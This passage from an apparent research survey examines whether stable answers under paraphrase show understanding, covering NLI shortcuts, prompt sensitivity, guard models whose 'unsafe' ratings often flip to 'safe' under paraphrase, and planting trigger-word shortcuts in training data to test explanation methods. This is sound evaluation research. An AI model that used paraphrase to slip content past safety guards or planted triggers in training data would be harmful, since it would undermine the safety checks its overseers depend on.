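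PaRTE provides evidence that inconsistency can be low because the paraphrases change too little of the wording. Verma and colleagues found that all five of their models changed more predictions, by 3.6 to 6 percentage points, when both the premise and the hypothesis were reworded than when only one was. A test that rewords only part of the input will therefore usually produce fewer changed predictions. The earlier comparison between human and automatic paraphrases supports the same conclusion.

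### Evidence that favors the argument

If shortcuts and constant output explained most stable answers, crude models should often look more consistent than better ones, but on PaRTE they did not. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of unchanged predictions that were wrong both times, calculated from the published accuracies and flip rates.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Flip rate | Unchanged predictions that were wrong |
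|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0 | 15.3 | 45 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 16.7 | 48 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 9.5 | 25 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 10.1 | 17 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 8.0 | 14 |

The bag-of-words model changed almost twice as many predictions as RoBERTa. Both had learned the task from MultiNLI, so they had the same shortcuts available. However, the bag-of-words model was barely more accurate than guessing on these examples, and Verma and colleagues suggest that its low accuracy may be connected with its instability. GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but changed slightly more predictions, so accuracy and consistency do not always improve together.

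The last column separates the models much more clearly than the flip rate does. The bag-of-words model kept 85 percent of its predictions after rewording, and RoBERTa kept 92 percent. Nearly half of the predictions that the bag-of-words model kept were wrong, compared with one in seven for RoBERTa. Consistency under rewording alone is therefore little reason to trust a prediction from the bag-of-words model.

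RoBERTa was also more consistent when it was right, changing 5.5 percent of its correct predictions and 20.9 percent of its incorrect ones. Elazar and colleagues found something similar in their study of factual statements. When BERT-large produced the correct fact for at least one wording, 65 percent of pairs of wordings led to the same answer, compared with 48 percent when it never did. We would expect this if knowledge made answers stable. It could also happen if models are more confident when they are right, since a small change in wording is less likely to reverse a confident prediction, but shortcuts can produce confident predictions too.

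The effect of pretraining is harder to explain by constant output. Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned five related models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion tokens of general text. Accuracy and P_C both rose with each increase in pretraining data. Consistency improved fastest up to 100 million tokens. After that, the share of variance due to wording stayed about the same, so P_C rose mainly because accuracy did.

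Pretraining plausibly helps a model recognize that different words can mean the same thing, which is part of understanding a text. But the same ability could make a shortcut more stable by extending a rule based on "awful" to its synonyms.

Results from larger models are also mixed. Faghih and colleagues tested the Qwen 3 family on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). In the table, "changed" is the percentage of questions where the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the wordings.

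| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K changed | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7 | 17.7 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 21.8 |
| 8 billion | 93.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 16.3 |
| 32 billion | 94.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.0 |

On the math problems, the larger models were more accurate and much more consistent, as the argument predicts. On the factual questions, the smallest model was the most consistent because it declined to answer 90 percent of them. The "changed" columns alone do not show that the models' consistency had different causes on the two tests.

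### Do artifacts explain the results?

Srikanth and colleagues tested the role of shortcuts more directly. They divided the defeasible problems into two groups using their partial-input model, which saw only the new piece of information. Problems whose original wording this model classified correctly were likely to contain an annotation artifact, and the rest were unlikely to. The team then measured the ordinary RoBERTa model's consistency on both groups. The table gives the weighted results in percent, and the last column is again calculated from the other two.

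| Dataset | Artifact | Accuracy on paraphrases | P_C | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | likely | 85.8 | 91.4 | 35 |
| SNLI | unlikely | 79.6 | 84.0 | 49 |
| ATOMIC | likely | 78.0 | 87.4 | 37 |
| ATOMIC | unlikely | 79.2 | 86.5 | 41 |
| Social | likely | 85.8 | 90.9 | 37 |
| Social | unlikely | 90.7 | 93.5 | 39 |

The researchers wanted to know whether artifacts explain inconsistency. A model that relied on an artifact might change its answer when a paraphrase removed the artifact. It would then be inconsistent mainly on problems that originally contained artifacts. RoBERTa was inconsistent on problems with and without them, so the researchers reasonably concluded that artifacts could not be the whole cause.

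If surviving artifacts explain consistency, P_C should be higher on the problems likely to contain them. It was clearly higher for SNLI and slightly higher for ATOMIC, but lower for Social. However, RoBERTa was also more accurate on the Social problems without a likely artifact, and higher accuracy raises P_C. The share of variance due to wording, which takes accuracy into account, was lower for problems with a likely artifact in all three datasets.

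This is some evidence that shortcuts survive paraphrasing, but it depends on the weighting. Without the weighting, the P_C values of the two groups differ by less than one point in every dataset (for SNLI, 74.7 and 75.1). Each dataset also has only 250 original problems, divided between the two groups.

The researchers based their earlier conclusion that most artifacts did not survive the rewording on the partial-input model's weighted accuracy, which was 54 to 59 percent on paraphrases of the "likely" problems. Without the weighting, its accuracy was 77 to 82 percent.

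The results for the other group make that conclusion doubtful. If paraphrasing had removed most of the cues, the partial-input model should have had to guess, and its accuracy on problems it first got wrong should have risen from zero towards 50 percent. It was 21 to 29 percent without the weighting and only 7 to 8 percent with it. Taken at face value, the weighted figures mean the model kept more than 90 percent of its wrong answers but little more than half of its correct ones.

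One possible explanation is that the weighted figures are shares of the whole dataset instead of shares of each group. For SNLI, the two figures, 54.6 and 6.9 percent, add up to 61.5 percent, which is close to the 65 percent that a similar partial-input model scored on the ordinary test set in Srikanth and Rudinger's experiments. If the groups made up 65 and 35 percent of the weighted problems, accuracy within them would be 84 and 20 percent, almost the same as without the weighting (82 and 21). In that case, little would remain of the evidence that most artifacts disappeared.

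The partial-input model was never given the hypothesis whose likelihood it was supposed to judge, so it could not do the task as intended. In the unweighted figures, it still kept its original answer, right or wrong, on roughly 70 to 80 percent of the human paraphrases.

Dividing the problems by the partial-input model's success also has limits that no weighting can fix. Some problems in the "likely" group contain no artifact, because the model can guess correctly. Suppose the model is always right when there is an artifact, guesses between the two labels otherwise, and is right 65 percent of the time overall. Then 30 percent of all problems contain artifacts, and the model gets another 35 percent right by guessing. More than half of the "likely" group would have no artifact.

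The "unlikely" group may contain shortcuts of another kind. Feng and colleagues built an artificial version of SNLI in which two code words, one in each sentence, together revealed the label. Neither word was informative by itself, so a model given one sentence could only guess, but a model given both could be right every time without any inference. A partial-input model would classify every such example as unlikely to contain an artifact.

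The results of Srikanth and colleagues do not show how much of RoBERTa's consistency comes from shortcuts, because the full model may also ignore an artifact that is present.

### How much a stable answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation, such as low inconsistency, favors understanding over reliance on a shortcut. It is the probability of the observation if the classifier understands the text, divided by its probability if the classifier relies on a shortcut. Multiplying the previous odds of understanding by this ratio gives the new odds.

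Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier with robust understanding gives two paraphrases the same answer 95 percent of the time. The one-word "awful" rule does so 90.5 percent of the time if each paraphrase has a 95 percent chance of keeping the word. Suppose also that the classifier with understanding correctly changes its answer on 90 percent of contrast examples, and the rule does so on 10 percent. A tester who initially considers the two explanations equally likely would then reason as follows.

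| Observation | If it understands | If it uses the shortcut | Likelihood ratio | New probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to two paraphrases | 0.95 | 0.905 | 1.05 | 51% |
| Different answers to two paraphrases | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.53 | 34% |
| Correct change on a contrast example | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |

A single agreement between paraphrases hardly changes the tester's opinion. About 45 independent agreements in a row would provide as much evidence as one correct change of prediction on a contrast example. A disagreement is more informative than an agreement, which fits the view that stability is closer to a necessary condition for understanding than a sufficient one.

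A very large paraphrase test could distinguish 95 percent agreement from 90.5 percent, but this helps only if the tester knows what agreement rate the shortcut would produce. A rule that responds to any of three negative words can reach 98 percent. If that rule is the alternative to understanding, each agreement would be slight evidence against understanding, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.98 = 0.97. More paraphrases of the same kind cannot solve this problem, because they don't tell the tester which shortcut the classifier might be using.

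Published results allow a rough comparison with real models. A tester might be given either RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model, trained on the defeasible SNLI problems, and have to work out which it is. Srikanth and colleagues found that RoBERTa's answers to two wordings of a problem were both right or both wrong 90.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for the bag-of-words model, so this result is only 1.1 times as likely with RoBERTa. Those figures are weighted. Without the weighting, they are 74.8 percent for RoBERTa and 82.2 percent for the bag-of-words model, so consistency would lead the tester to favor the bag-of-words model even when the model was RoBERTa.

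Srikanth and Rudinger tested the same two kinds of model on 300 of these problems after editing the hypothesis so that the correct label changed. RoBERTa was right on 75 to 76 percent of the edited problems and the bag-of-words model on 24.3 percent, a ratio of about 3.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bag-of-words model, because the researchers had selected problems that either it or a partial-input model originally classified correctly. Any model that kept its originally correct answer after the edit would be wrong.

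## Paraphrase tests of prompted language models and safety classifiers

RoBERTa and the bag-of-words model learned their task from thousands of labeled examples, but many classifiers today are language models that follow a written instruction. Rewording that instruction doesn't change any shortcut words in the text being classified, so the results of paraphrasing instructions and of paraphrasing texts need to be considered separately.

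### Rewording the instruction

Errica and colleagues tested four language models on five datasets. Two contain inference problems (CB and RTE), and the others involve classifying questions by type (TREC), encyclopedia entries by category (DBPedia) and scientific papers by field (Web of Science). The researchers used their 30 versions of the task description with three kinds of prompt: a simple one, one that described each label in detail, and one with a solved example for each label.

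The table shows some of the results. Sensitivity ranges from 0, when the label never changes, to 1. The F1 score used here equals accuracy when each text receives exactly one label.

| Model and dataset | Prompt | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, CB | solved examples | 0.014 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral, CB | simple | 0.203 | 0.67 |
| Mixtral, CB | solved examples | 0.017 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral, CB | detailed labels | 0.013 | 0.79 |
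| Llama 3 70B, Web of Science | solved examples | 0.030 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B, RTE | simple | 0.157 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B, RTE | solved examples | 0.048 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral, RTE | simple | 0.195 | 0.81 |

When given solved examples, Llama 3 and Mixtral were almost equally insensitive to paraphrase on CB, but Llama 3 scored 0.94 and Mixtral only 0.65. Adding the examples cut Mixtral's sensitivity by more than 90 percent but slightly lowered its score. A developer without correct labels could easily mistake the drop in sensitivity for an improvement.

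Errica and colleagues suggest that when a model has low sensitivity, there may be "no further room for improvement" through the prompt. But in their own data, detailed label descriptions raised Mixtral's score on CB to 0.79 while its sensitivity stayed about as low.

High sensitivity was useful for finding faults in a prompt. The ten TREC questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive all asked for a date, such as when Hawaii became a state, and the simple prompt did not say that dates belong in the "number" category. Across the 30 instructions, Llama 3 got 152 of 300 answers to these questions right. After the researchers added a sentence about dates, it got 259 right.

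### Two explanations for unstable answers

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that incomplete prompts cause much of the instability that other researchers have reported. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each with and without training to follow instructions, on three text classification datasets and four multiple-choice ones. For each dataset, they compared ten minimal prompts, which for text classification neither state the task nor list the labels, with ten prompts that do both.

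Testers usually get a label from a minimal prompt by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the label words as the next word. For Llama 3.1 8B, these probabilities ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³¹. The model was very unlikely to produce any of the labels, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary. On the multiple-choice datasets, the spread in accuracy averaged 20 to 30 percent across minimal prompts and 2 to 3 percent across complete ones.

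Complete prompts did not always help. On AG News, a set of news articles labeled by topic, they often gave lower accuracy than minimal prompts. The most reliable remedy was to add two solved examples per label and use a model trained to follow instructions.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame the scoring instead. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instruction and the answer format but left the question unchanged. Rigid scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options or extracts an answer by fixed rules, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. They compared rigid scoring with having another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

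On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. On math problems, carefully written scoring rules gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the instability comes from poorly written rules rather than from rule-based scoring in general.

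The two explanations overlap, since both concern comparing label probabilities. Neither fully accounts for the results of Errica and colleagues, whose prompts described the task and listed the labels. However, the researchers counted any invalid output as an extra label, so formatting errors may explain part of the sensitivity they measured.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions per benchmark, with one model tested on each benchmark. On 73 percent of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, which they treat as evidence that templates hardly matter. But correctness changed at least once on the other 27 percent, even without rigid scoring. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, correctness changed on 14 percent of the questions, even though its overall accuracy barely moved.

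### Rewording the question

Faghih and colleagues also looked at individual questions, and they reworded the questions themselves. The table shows two measures for GPT-4.1, with the highest value among all 13 models in parentheses. "Changed" is again the percentage of questions where the original wording's result differed from the most common result, and "mixed" is the percentage where at least two wordings led to different results.

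| Test | Questions | Changed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,129 | 13.9 (21.8) | 29.7 (47.2) |
| TruthfulQA | 511 | 9.1 (23.1) | 21.0 (47.4) |
| GSM8K | 989 | 3.1 (17.7) | 15.1 (47.6) |
| MATH-500 | 152 | 4.9 (23.3) | 7.7 (31.8) |

The figures of 23 and 47 percent come from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. On the two factual tests, they also include switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Still, rigid scoring probably does not explain most of the changes, because the researchers graded free-form answers and treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. The stricter check on GPT-4.1-mini suggested that faulty paraphrases may explain some of the changes.

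Faghih and colleagues also compare the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording with the share it answers correctly in all wordings. They interpret the difference as knowledge the model has but cannot reliably retrieve, although some of the isolated correct answers may be lucky guesses. When they asked seven models to reword each SimpleQA question before answering it, six gave more correct answers, but some also gave many more wrong ones. Qwen-2.5 7B declined to answer less often, so its correct answers rose from 0.5 to 1.1 percent and its wrong answers from 2.4 to 21.8 percent.

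| Study | What the testers reworded | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Errica and colleagues | instruction | changes of label on each text |
| Pecher and colleagues | instruction | spread of accuracy across prompts |
| Hua and colleagues | instruction and answer format | spread of accuracy, and ranking of models |
| Faghih and colleagues | question | changes of result on each question |

Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust than researchers had believed, while Faghih and colleagues conclude that they are much less stable than standard tests suggest. The two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions. In both, overall accuracy changed little once the scoring was adequate, but whether a model answered a given question correctly changed fairly often.

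GPT-4.1-mini appears in both studies. On SimpleQA, its correctness varied across the templates for 12 percent of questions, and its results varied across rewordings of the question for 18 percent. On math problems, the figures were 32 percent across templates and 7.5 percent across rewordings. The comparison is loose because Hua and colleagues graded only 50 questions per benchmark and also changed the answer format, but it doesn't support the idea that rewording the instruction is always the milder test. The main remaining dispute is whether a model should count as robust if its accuracy is steady but its individual answers shift. It should not count as robust for a developer who needs a dependable answer about a particular text.

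### Checking stable answers

All four groups looked for causes of instability, but none reports a partial-input baseline or a test with edits that change the correct label. They therefore cannot tell whether the stable answers came from shortcuts. Errica and colleagues inspected individual texts to improve the prompt, but only the most sensitive ones.

Pecher and colleagues come closest to examining how a model arrives at its answers. They trained a separate classifier to predict the correct label from the model's internal state, and it often succeeded even with minimal prompts. They conclude that the model can do the task internally but fails to output the result. However, the classifier could also succeed by detecting a shortcut feature in the internal state, so its success does not prove that the model can do the task.

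Prompted models can give the same answer to almost every input. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to decide whether a person or an AI system had written a text. In 23 of 36 conditions with a plain prompt, they gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. For some models, the answer depended heavily on which option the prompt named first. On one set of short chats, OLMo 2 answered "AI" 89 percent of the time with one order and never with the other. A test that paraphrased the chats but kept the options in the same order would probably have made this model look very stable.

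*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tests four systems that answer questions about microscope images of tissue. Paraphrasing changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. The most stable system, SlideChat, was no less accurate when the researchers removed the image or replaced it with the wrong one. This partial-input check showed that SlideChat's answers were stable at least partly because they did not depend on the image, which a paraphrase test could not have revealed.

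### Results for newer models

Newer models do well on simple rewordings but still make errors on logically harder ones. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote four new versions of each of 350 logic questions and tested several models in April 2026. In a contrapositive, for example, "if it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". They also negated each question so that a "yes" answer became "no" and vice versa. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a model answered both the original and the new version correctly.

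| Change (number of questions) | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rewording (300) | 99.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Double negation (350) | 98.0 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 84.6 |
| Contrapositive (290) | 98.6 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| Negated question (350) | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 94.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to shortcuts, because a model that ignored "not" would fail on it, and these models clearly didn't. However, the questions follow fixed templates, so the results may not carry over to more natural text. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3 percent of them.

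More reasoning raised that figure to 85.4 percent for GPT-5.4-mini but did not help GPT-5.4 overall. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about what is true of all or some members of a group.

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used much harsher paraphrases, generated by a model trained to find rewordings that cause factual errors. GPT-5 had correctly answered 5,437 questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset. It got 9.9 percent of them wrong when given one paraphrase, and 26.0 percent wrong at least once when given five. On 9,912 questions from PopQA, the figures were 8.3 and 17.6 percent. These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary rewording causes errors. They may also include errors on paraphrases that changed the question's meaning, since the training rewarded any error-causing paraphrase that another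 language model accepted as equivalent.

Other recent results look better but are harder to interpret. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) found that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings of at least nine of ten scenarios. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four models' priorities across 262 reworded prompts, but overall rates can hide changes on individual prompts. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), both models gave very similar answers to 15 questions about bird flu and five rewordings of each. The study measured how similar whole answers were, but two similar answers can still disagree on an important fact.

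### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier that labels a user's message or an AI system's reply as safe or unsafe. A general-purpose language model can also do this if prompted to. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested both kinds on about 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks. Roughly half of the texts were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged 10 percent of the harmless texts but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones.

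Llama 3.1 8B flagged about 88 percent of the texts. Two unrelated sets of labels that each flagged that share would agree about 80 percent of the time, so even fairly high agreement between the model's labels for paraphrases would be weak evidence that those labels depended on the texts' meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran a paraphrase test on three families of dedicated guard models, each in two sizes. A guard gives each reply a probability of being safe, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. The researchers used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic statements. The same model then paraphrased the replies and discarded any paraphrase that it judged had changed the meaning.

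The label-flip rate here is the share of original replies for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. It is stricter than a flip rate that counts each paraphrase separately, and it tends to rise with the number of paraphrases. The table gives the rates, in percent, before and after training for agreement.

| Guard model | Original rated unsafe, before → after | Original rated safe, before → after |
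|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 |

Before training, most replies that a guard rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Some of these rating changes may have been correct, because the paraphrase filter was not very accurate. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64 percent of the pairs the filter accepted met the researchers' threshold for similarity, compared with 83 percent of those it accepted with at least 95 percent confidence.

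### Training for agreement

To make a guard more stable, Pinneri and Louizos trained it to move its score for each paraphrase of a reply toward a target calculated from its scores for all the paraphrases. This requires no human labels. Using the mean as the target usually gave the lowest flip rates, but scores drifted toward "safe" and accuracy fell by about one percentage point on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels. Pinneri and Louizos describe such a model as "robust in a trivial sense".

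Their preferred target, used in the table, depends on how the scores are distributed. It is near the lower quarter of the scores if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, and near the upper quarter if a few score much lower. Otherwise it is slightly below the middle, which favors caution.

With this target, all six guards had fewer flips among replies rated unsafe, but five had more flips among replies rated safe. Pinneri and Louizos average the results over three groups of replies: confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. Across the six guards, this average fell from 36 to 15 percent.

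That average is a poor guide to the total number of flips because it gives each group equal weight, regardless of size. Temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a model's confidence, reduced the average for ShieldGemma 2B from 35 to 1 percent without changing any label in the test, because it moved replies from one group to another.

For at least one guard, LLaMA Guard 1B, the total number of replies with at least one flip probably rose after training, even though the published average fell from 51 to 18 percent. The guard's published percentages fit a test set of about 2,050 replies, of which it rated 39 unsafe before training and 87 afterwards. If these inferred counts are right, the number of replies with at least one flip rose from 57 to 89.

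Accuracy on BeaverTails improved by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and stayed almost the same for Granite Guardian 2B. Both ShieldGemma models remained below 50 percent. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, a measure of calibration, shrank by 28 to 35 percent for LLaMA Guard and by 8 to 12 percent for ShieldGemma. It grew for both Granite models, from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller one and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger.

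### Whether the training removes a shortcut

The training target comes from the guard's own scores, so it contains no independent information about the correct label. The same method could be applied to a film review classifier that relies on the word "awful". If four of five paraphrases keep the word, the target will be close to "negative", and the classifier will learn to label the fifth, which uses "dreadful", as negative too. That label is correct, but the classifier may only have added a synonym to its rule, and it could still mislabel "far from awful". If most of the paraphrases had dropped the word, the training would instead have weakened the link between "awful" and the negative label.

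Safety data may well contain shortcuts of this kind that guard models could learn. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic language predicted the chosen reply with 89 percent precision in safety data that marks replies as chosen or rejected. Pinneri and Louizos give an example consistent with such a shortcut, in which one guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41. Making the two scores agree would correct an error, but it would not show that the guard had stopped relying on apologies.

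The improvement in accuracy is the best evidence that the training did something more useful. Pinneri and Louizos argue that it must have changed what the guards had learned, because rescaling confidence alone cannot change a label. But a general shift of scores toward "unsafe" could also change labels and raise accuracy, without making the guards any better at recognizing meaning. The results fit this explanation, since the target that raised scores reduced accuracy and the more cautious one improved it. Comparing the trained guards with the original ones at a stricter threshold would help to distinguish a general shift from a change in what the guards had learned.

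Results on individual examples are mixed. After training, LLaMA Guard 8B correctly changed its rating of a demeaning comment about women in computer science, and of its paraphrase, from safe to unsafe. But the researchers also treated "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in". The guard originally rated the first sentence safe (0.90) and the second unsafe (0.21). After training, it rated both unsafe (0.44 and 0.12). The labels now agreed, but only because the guard had begun to flag the first sentence, which sounds harmless and differs in meaning from the second.

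Pinneri and Louizos did not test edits that should change the label, so their results do not show whether the guards became undersensitive, as BERT and RoBERTa did after training with SAFER. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training that addresses keyword shortcuts more directly, using pairs of prompts that share a topic and, where possible, the same sensitive vocabulary, but differ in purpose so that only one is harmful. A word such as "malware" then appears under both labels, and a guard that relies on the word alone will misclassify one prompt in each pair. Training for agreement contains no such pairs, so a guard can meet its objective perfectly while still relying on the word.

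## Designing tasks and benchmarks that tell the explanations apart

A paraphrase test is more informative if it also includes comparisons where a classifier that relies on a shortcut would answer differently from one that understands the text. For each of five such comparisons, the table lists the rival explanation it can help rule out and its drawbacks.

| Addition | Rival explanation | Cost | Main objection |
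|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, bag-of-words and partial-input baselines, with the same consistency measure | constant output, an easy task | a few short training runs | weak baselines can miss a shortcut |
| Separate scores for paraphrases that keep a suspected cue and paraphrases that remove it | a surviving shortcut | extra paraphrases to write and check | covers only cues that someone suspects |
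| Paraphrases by people as well as models | timid paraphrases | pay for writers and reviewers | people also change the meaning more |
| A contrast example for every paraphrase set | constant output, a surviving shortcut | a few minutes per edit | no set of edits covers every change that matters |
| A joint score that requires every wording and the contrast example to be right | constant output, a surviving shortcut | no further data | hides the reason for a failure |

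### Baselines, cues and paraphrasers

A consistency score means little without a crude method's score on the same texts for comparison. Srikanth and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model on abductive problems and found it perfectly consistent at about 52 percent accuracy, so high consistency on those problems proves little. For multiple-choice questions, a partial-input baseline can use the answer options without the question. This baseline would have suited the experiment by Lunardi and colleagues, who reworded only the questions.

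A tester who suspects a particular cue can keep it in half the paraphrases of each text and remove it from the other half. On negative reviews that contain "awful", the one-word rule is right on every paraphrase that keeps the word and wrong on the rest. A single score would average the two results to 50 percent and hide the pattern. A model may also do worse without the cue because the new wording is harder, so the tester should include paraphrases that remove some other word of similar frequency.

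*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) compares accuracy on UK Employment Tribunal test texts that annotators marked as giving away the outcome with accuracy on the rest. The researchers also audited 5,000 three-word phrases and flagged 200 as suspect, including "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". The marked and unmarked texts describe different cases, however, so one group may be harder. Comparing a text with its paraphrase avoids this problem because both versions describe the same case.

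Human paraphrases are worth the extra cost because a model's paraphrases depend on its tendencies and instructions. For example, Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations. This reduces the risk of reversing a question's meaning, but the test is then unlikely to show how a model responds to paraphrases that contain "not". Human writers change the wording more freely, so other people should solve the reworded problems without seeing the originals, to check that the labels are still correct.

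### A joint score

Contrast examples are usually quick to write, so a tester can add one to every paraphrase set and give credit for a set only if the classifier labels all the wordings and the contrast example correctly.

Suppose a test has 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, each with four wordings and one contrast example. "Awful" appears in every wording of 40 negative reviews and in no wording of the other 60 reviews. When editors make those 40 reviews positive to create contrast examples, they keep the word in 30 ("far from awful") and replace it in 10. They use "awful" in 5 of the contrast examples for the 50 positive reviews and in none of those for the other 10 negative reviews.

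The table compares three classifiers on this test, in percent. The classifier that follows the meaning gets all four wordings right in 88 sets, three of four in 10 sets and none in 2 sets. Agreement is the share of distinct pairs of wordings that receive the same label.

| Classifier | Accuracy on wordings | Agreement | Every wording right | Contrast example right | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
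| Always "positive" | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| One-word "awful" rule | 90 | 100 | 90 | 25 | 15 |
| Follows the meaning | 95.5 | 95 | 88 | 92 | 82 |

The one-word rule has higher agreement than the classifier that follows the meaning, and its accuracy is only 5.5 points lower, but the joint score separates them by 67 points. The constant classifier has a joint score of zero because every set contains both labels. Random guessing would score 1/32, or about 3 percent.

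The result depends on how the editors changed the reviews. If they had replaced "awful" in all 40 reviews and added it to all 50 positive ones, the rule's joint score would have been 90 percent. Contrast examples therefore have to change the label and also break its link to the suspected cue.

The joint score, like the share of sets with every wording correct, becomes stricter as sets grow, so a benchmark should use the same number of texts in every set. It should also report the separate scores so that readers can see why a model failed.

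### Counting problems instead of paraphrases

Eight wordings of one problem provide less evidence than eight different problems. A model that lacks the knowledge to solve the problem will probably fail on all eight wordings, so those failures amount to little more than one observation. A tester who treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the result.

The variance formula of Srikanth and colleagues shows by how much. As before, θ is a model's accuracy within one paraphrase set. With n problems and m wordings of each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

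Var(θ)/n + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(nm).

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, so the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and wording accounts for 40 percent of that variance. With 250 problems and eight wordings of each, the variance of the measured accuracy is 0.096/250 + 0.064/2,000 = 0.000416. More wordings per problem would reduce only the second term. The standard error is the square root of the total, about 2.0 percentage points. Treating the 2,000 texts as independent would understate it as 0.9 points.

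| Problems | Wordings per problem | Texts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 16 | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 8 | 4,000 | 1.4 |

Doubling the number of problems improves the precision of a score far more than doubling the number of wordings per problem. To estimate the uncertainty in a consistency score, the tester can compute the agreement within each problem and then the standard error of those values across problems. The tester can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole problems at random with replacement, keeping all their wordings together, and recalculates the score for each draw.

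Lunardi and colleagues measured the uncertainty in benchmark scores that comes from how questions are worded. They built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one wording of every question. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wordings than on typical mixtures, and one did worse. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The spread of scores does not show how much they would change with new questions, because every version contains the same questions.

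Ravuru and Srivastava found no reliable effect on BERT when they edited out "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Their 55 accepted edits for this pattern came from only 27 distinct examples, which they correctly used as the sample size. BERT's probability for contradiction fell by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation, where they had 421 examples. They calculated that a test with so few examples had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so BERT may still rely on this pattern.

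### Planting a shortcut to test an explanation method

These tests help only with cues that the tester already suspects. Testers can look for others with an explanation method that scores each word by its influence on the classifier's answer, but these methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared four common methods on the word "eastwood" in a film review. One method gave it the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in between.

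To find out which methods to trust, they planted shortcuts and checked whether each method found them:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the planted words, and set the labels to match. Add these copies to the original data.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The classifier trained on the mixed data should be right almost every time, and the other should do no better than chance.
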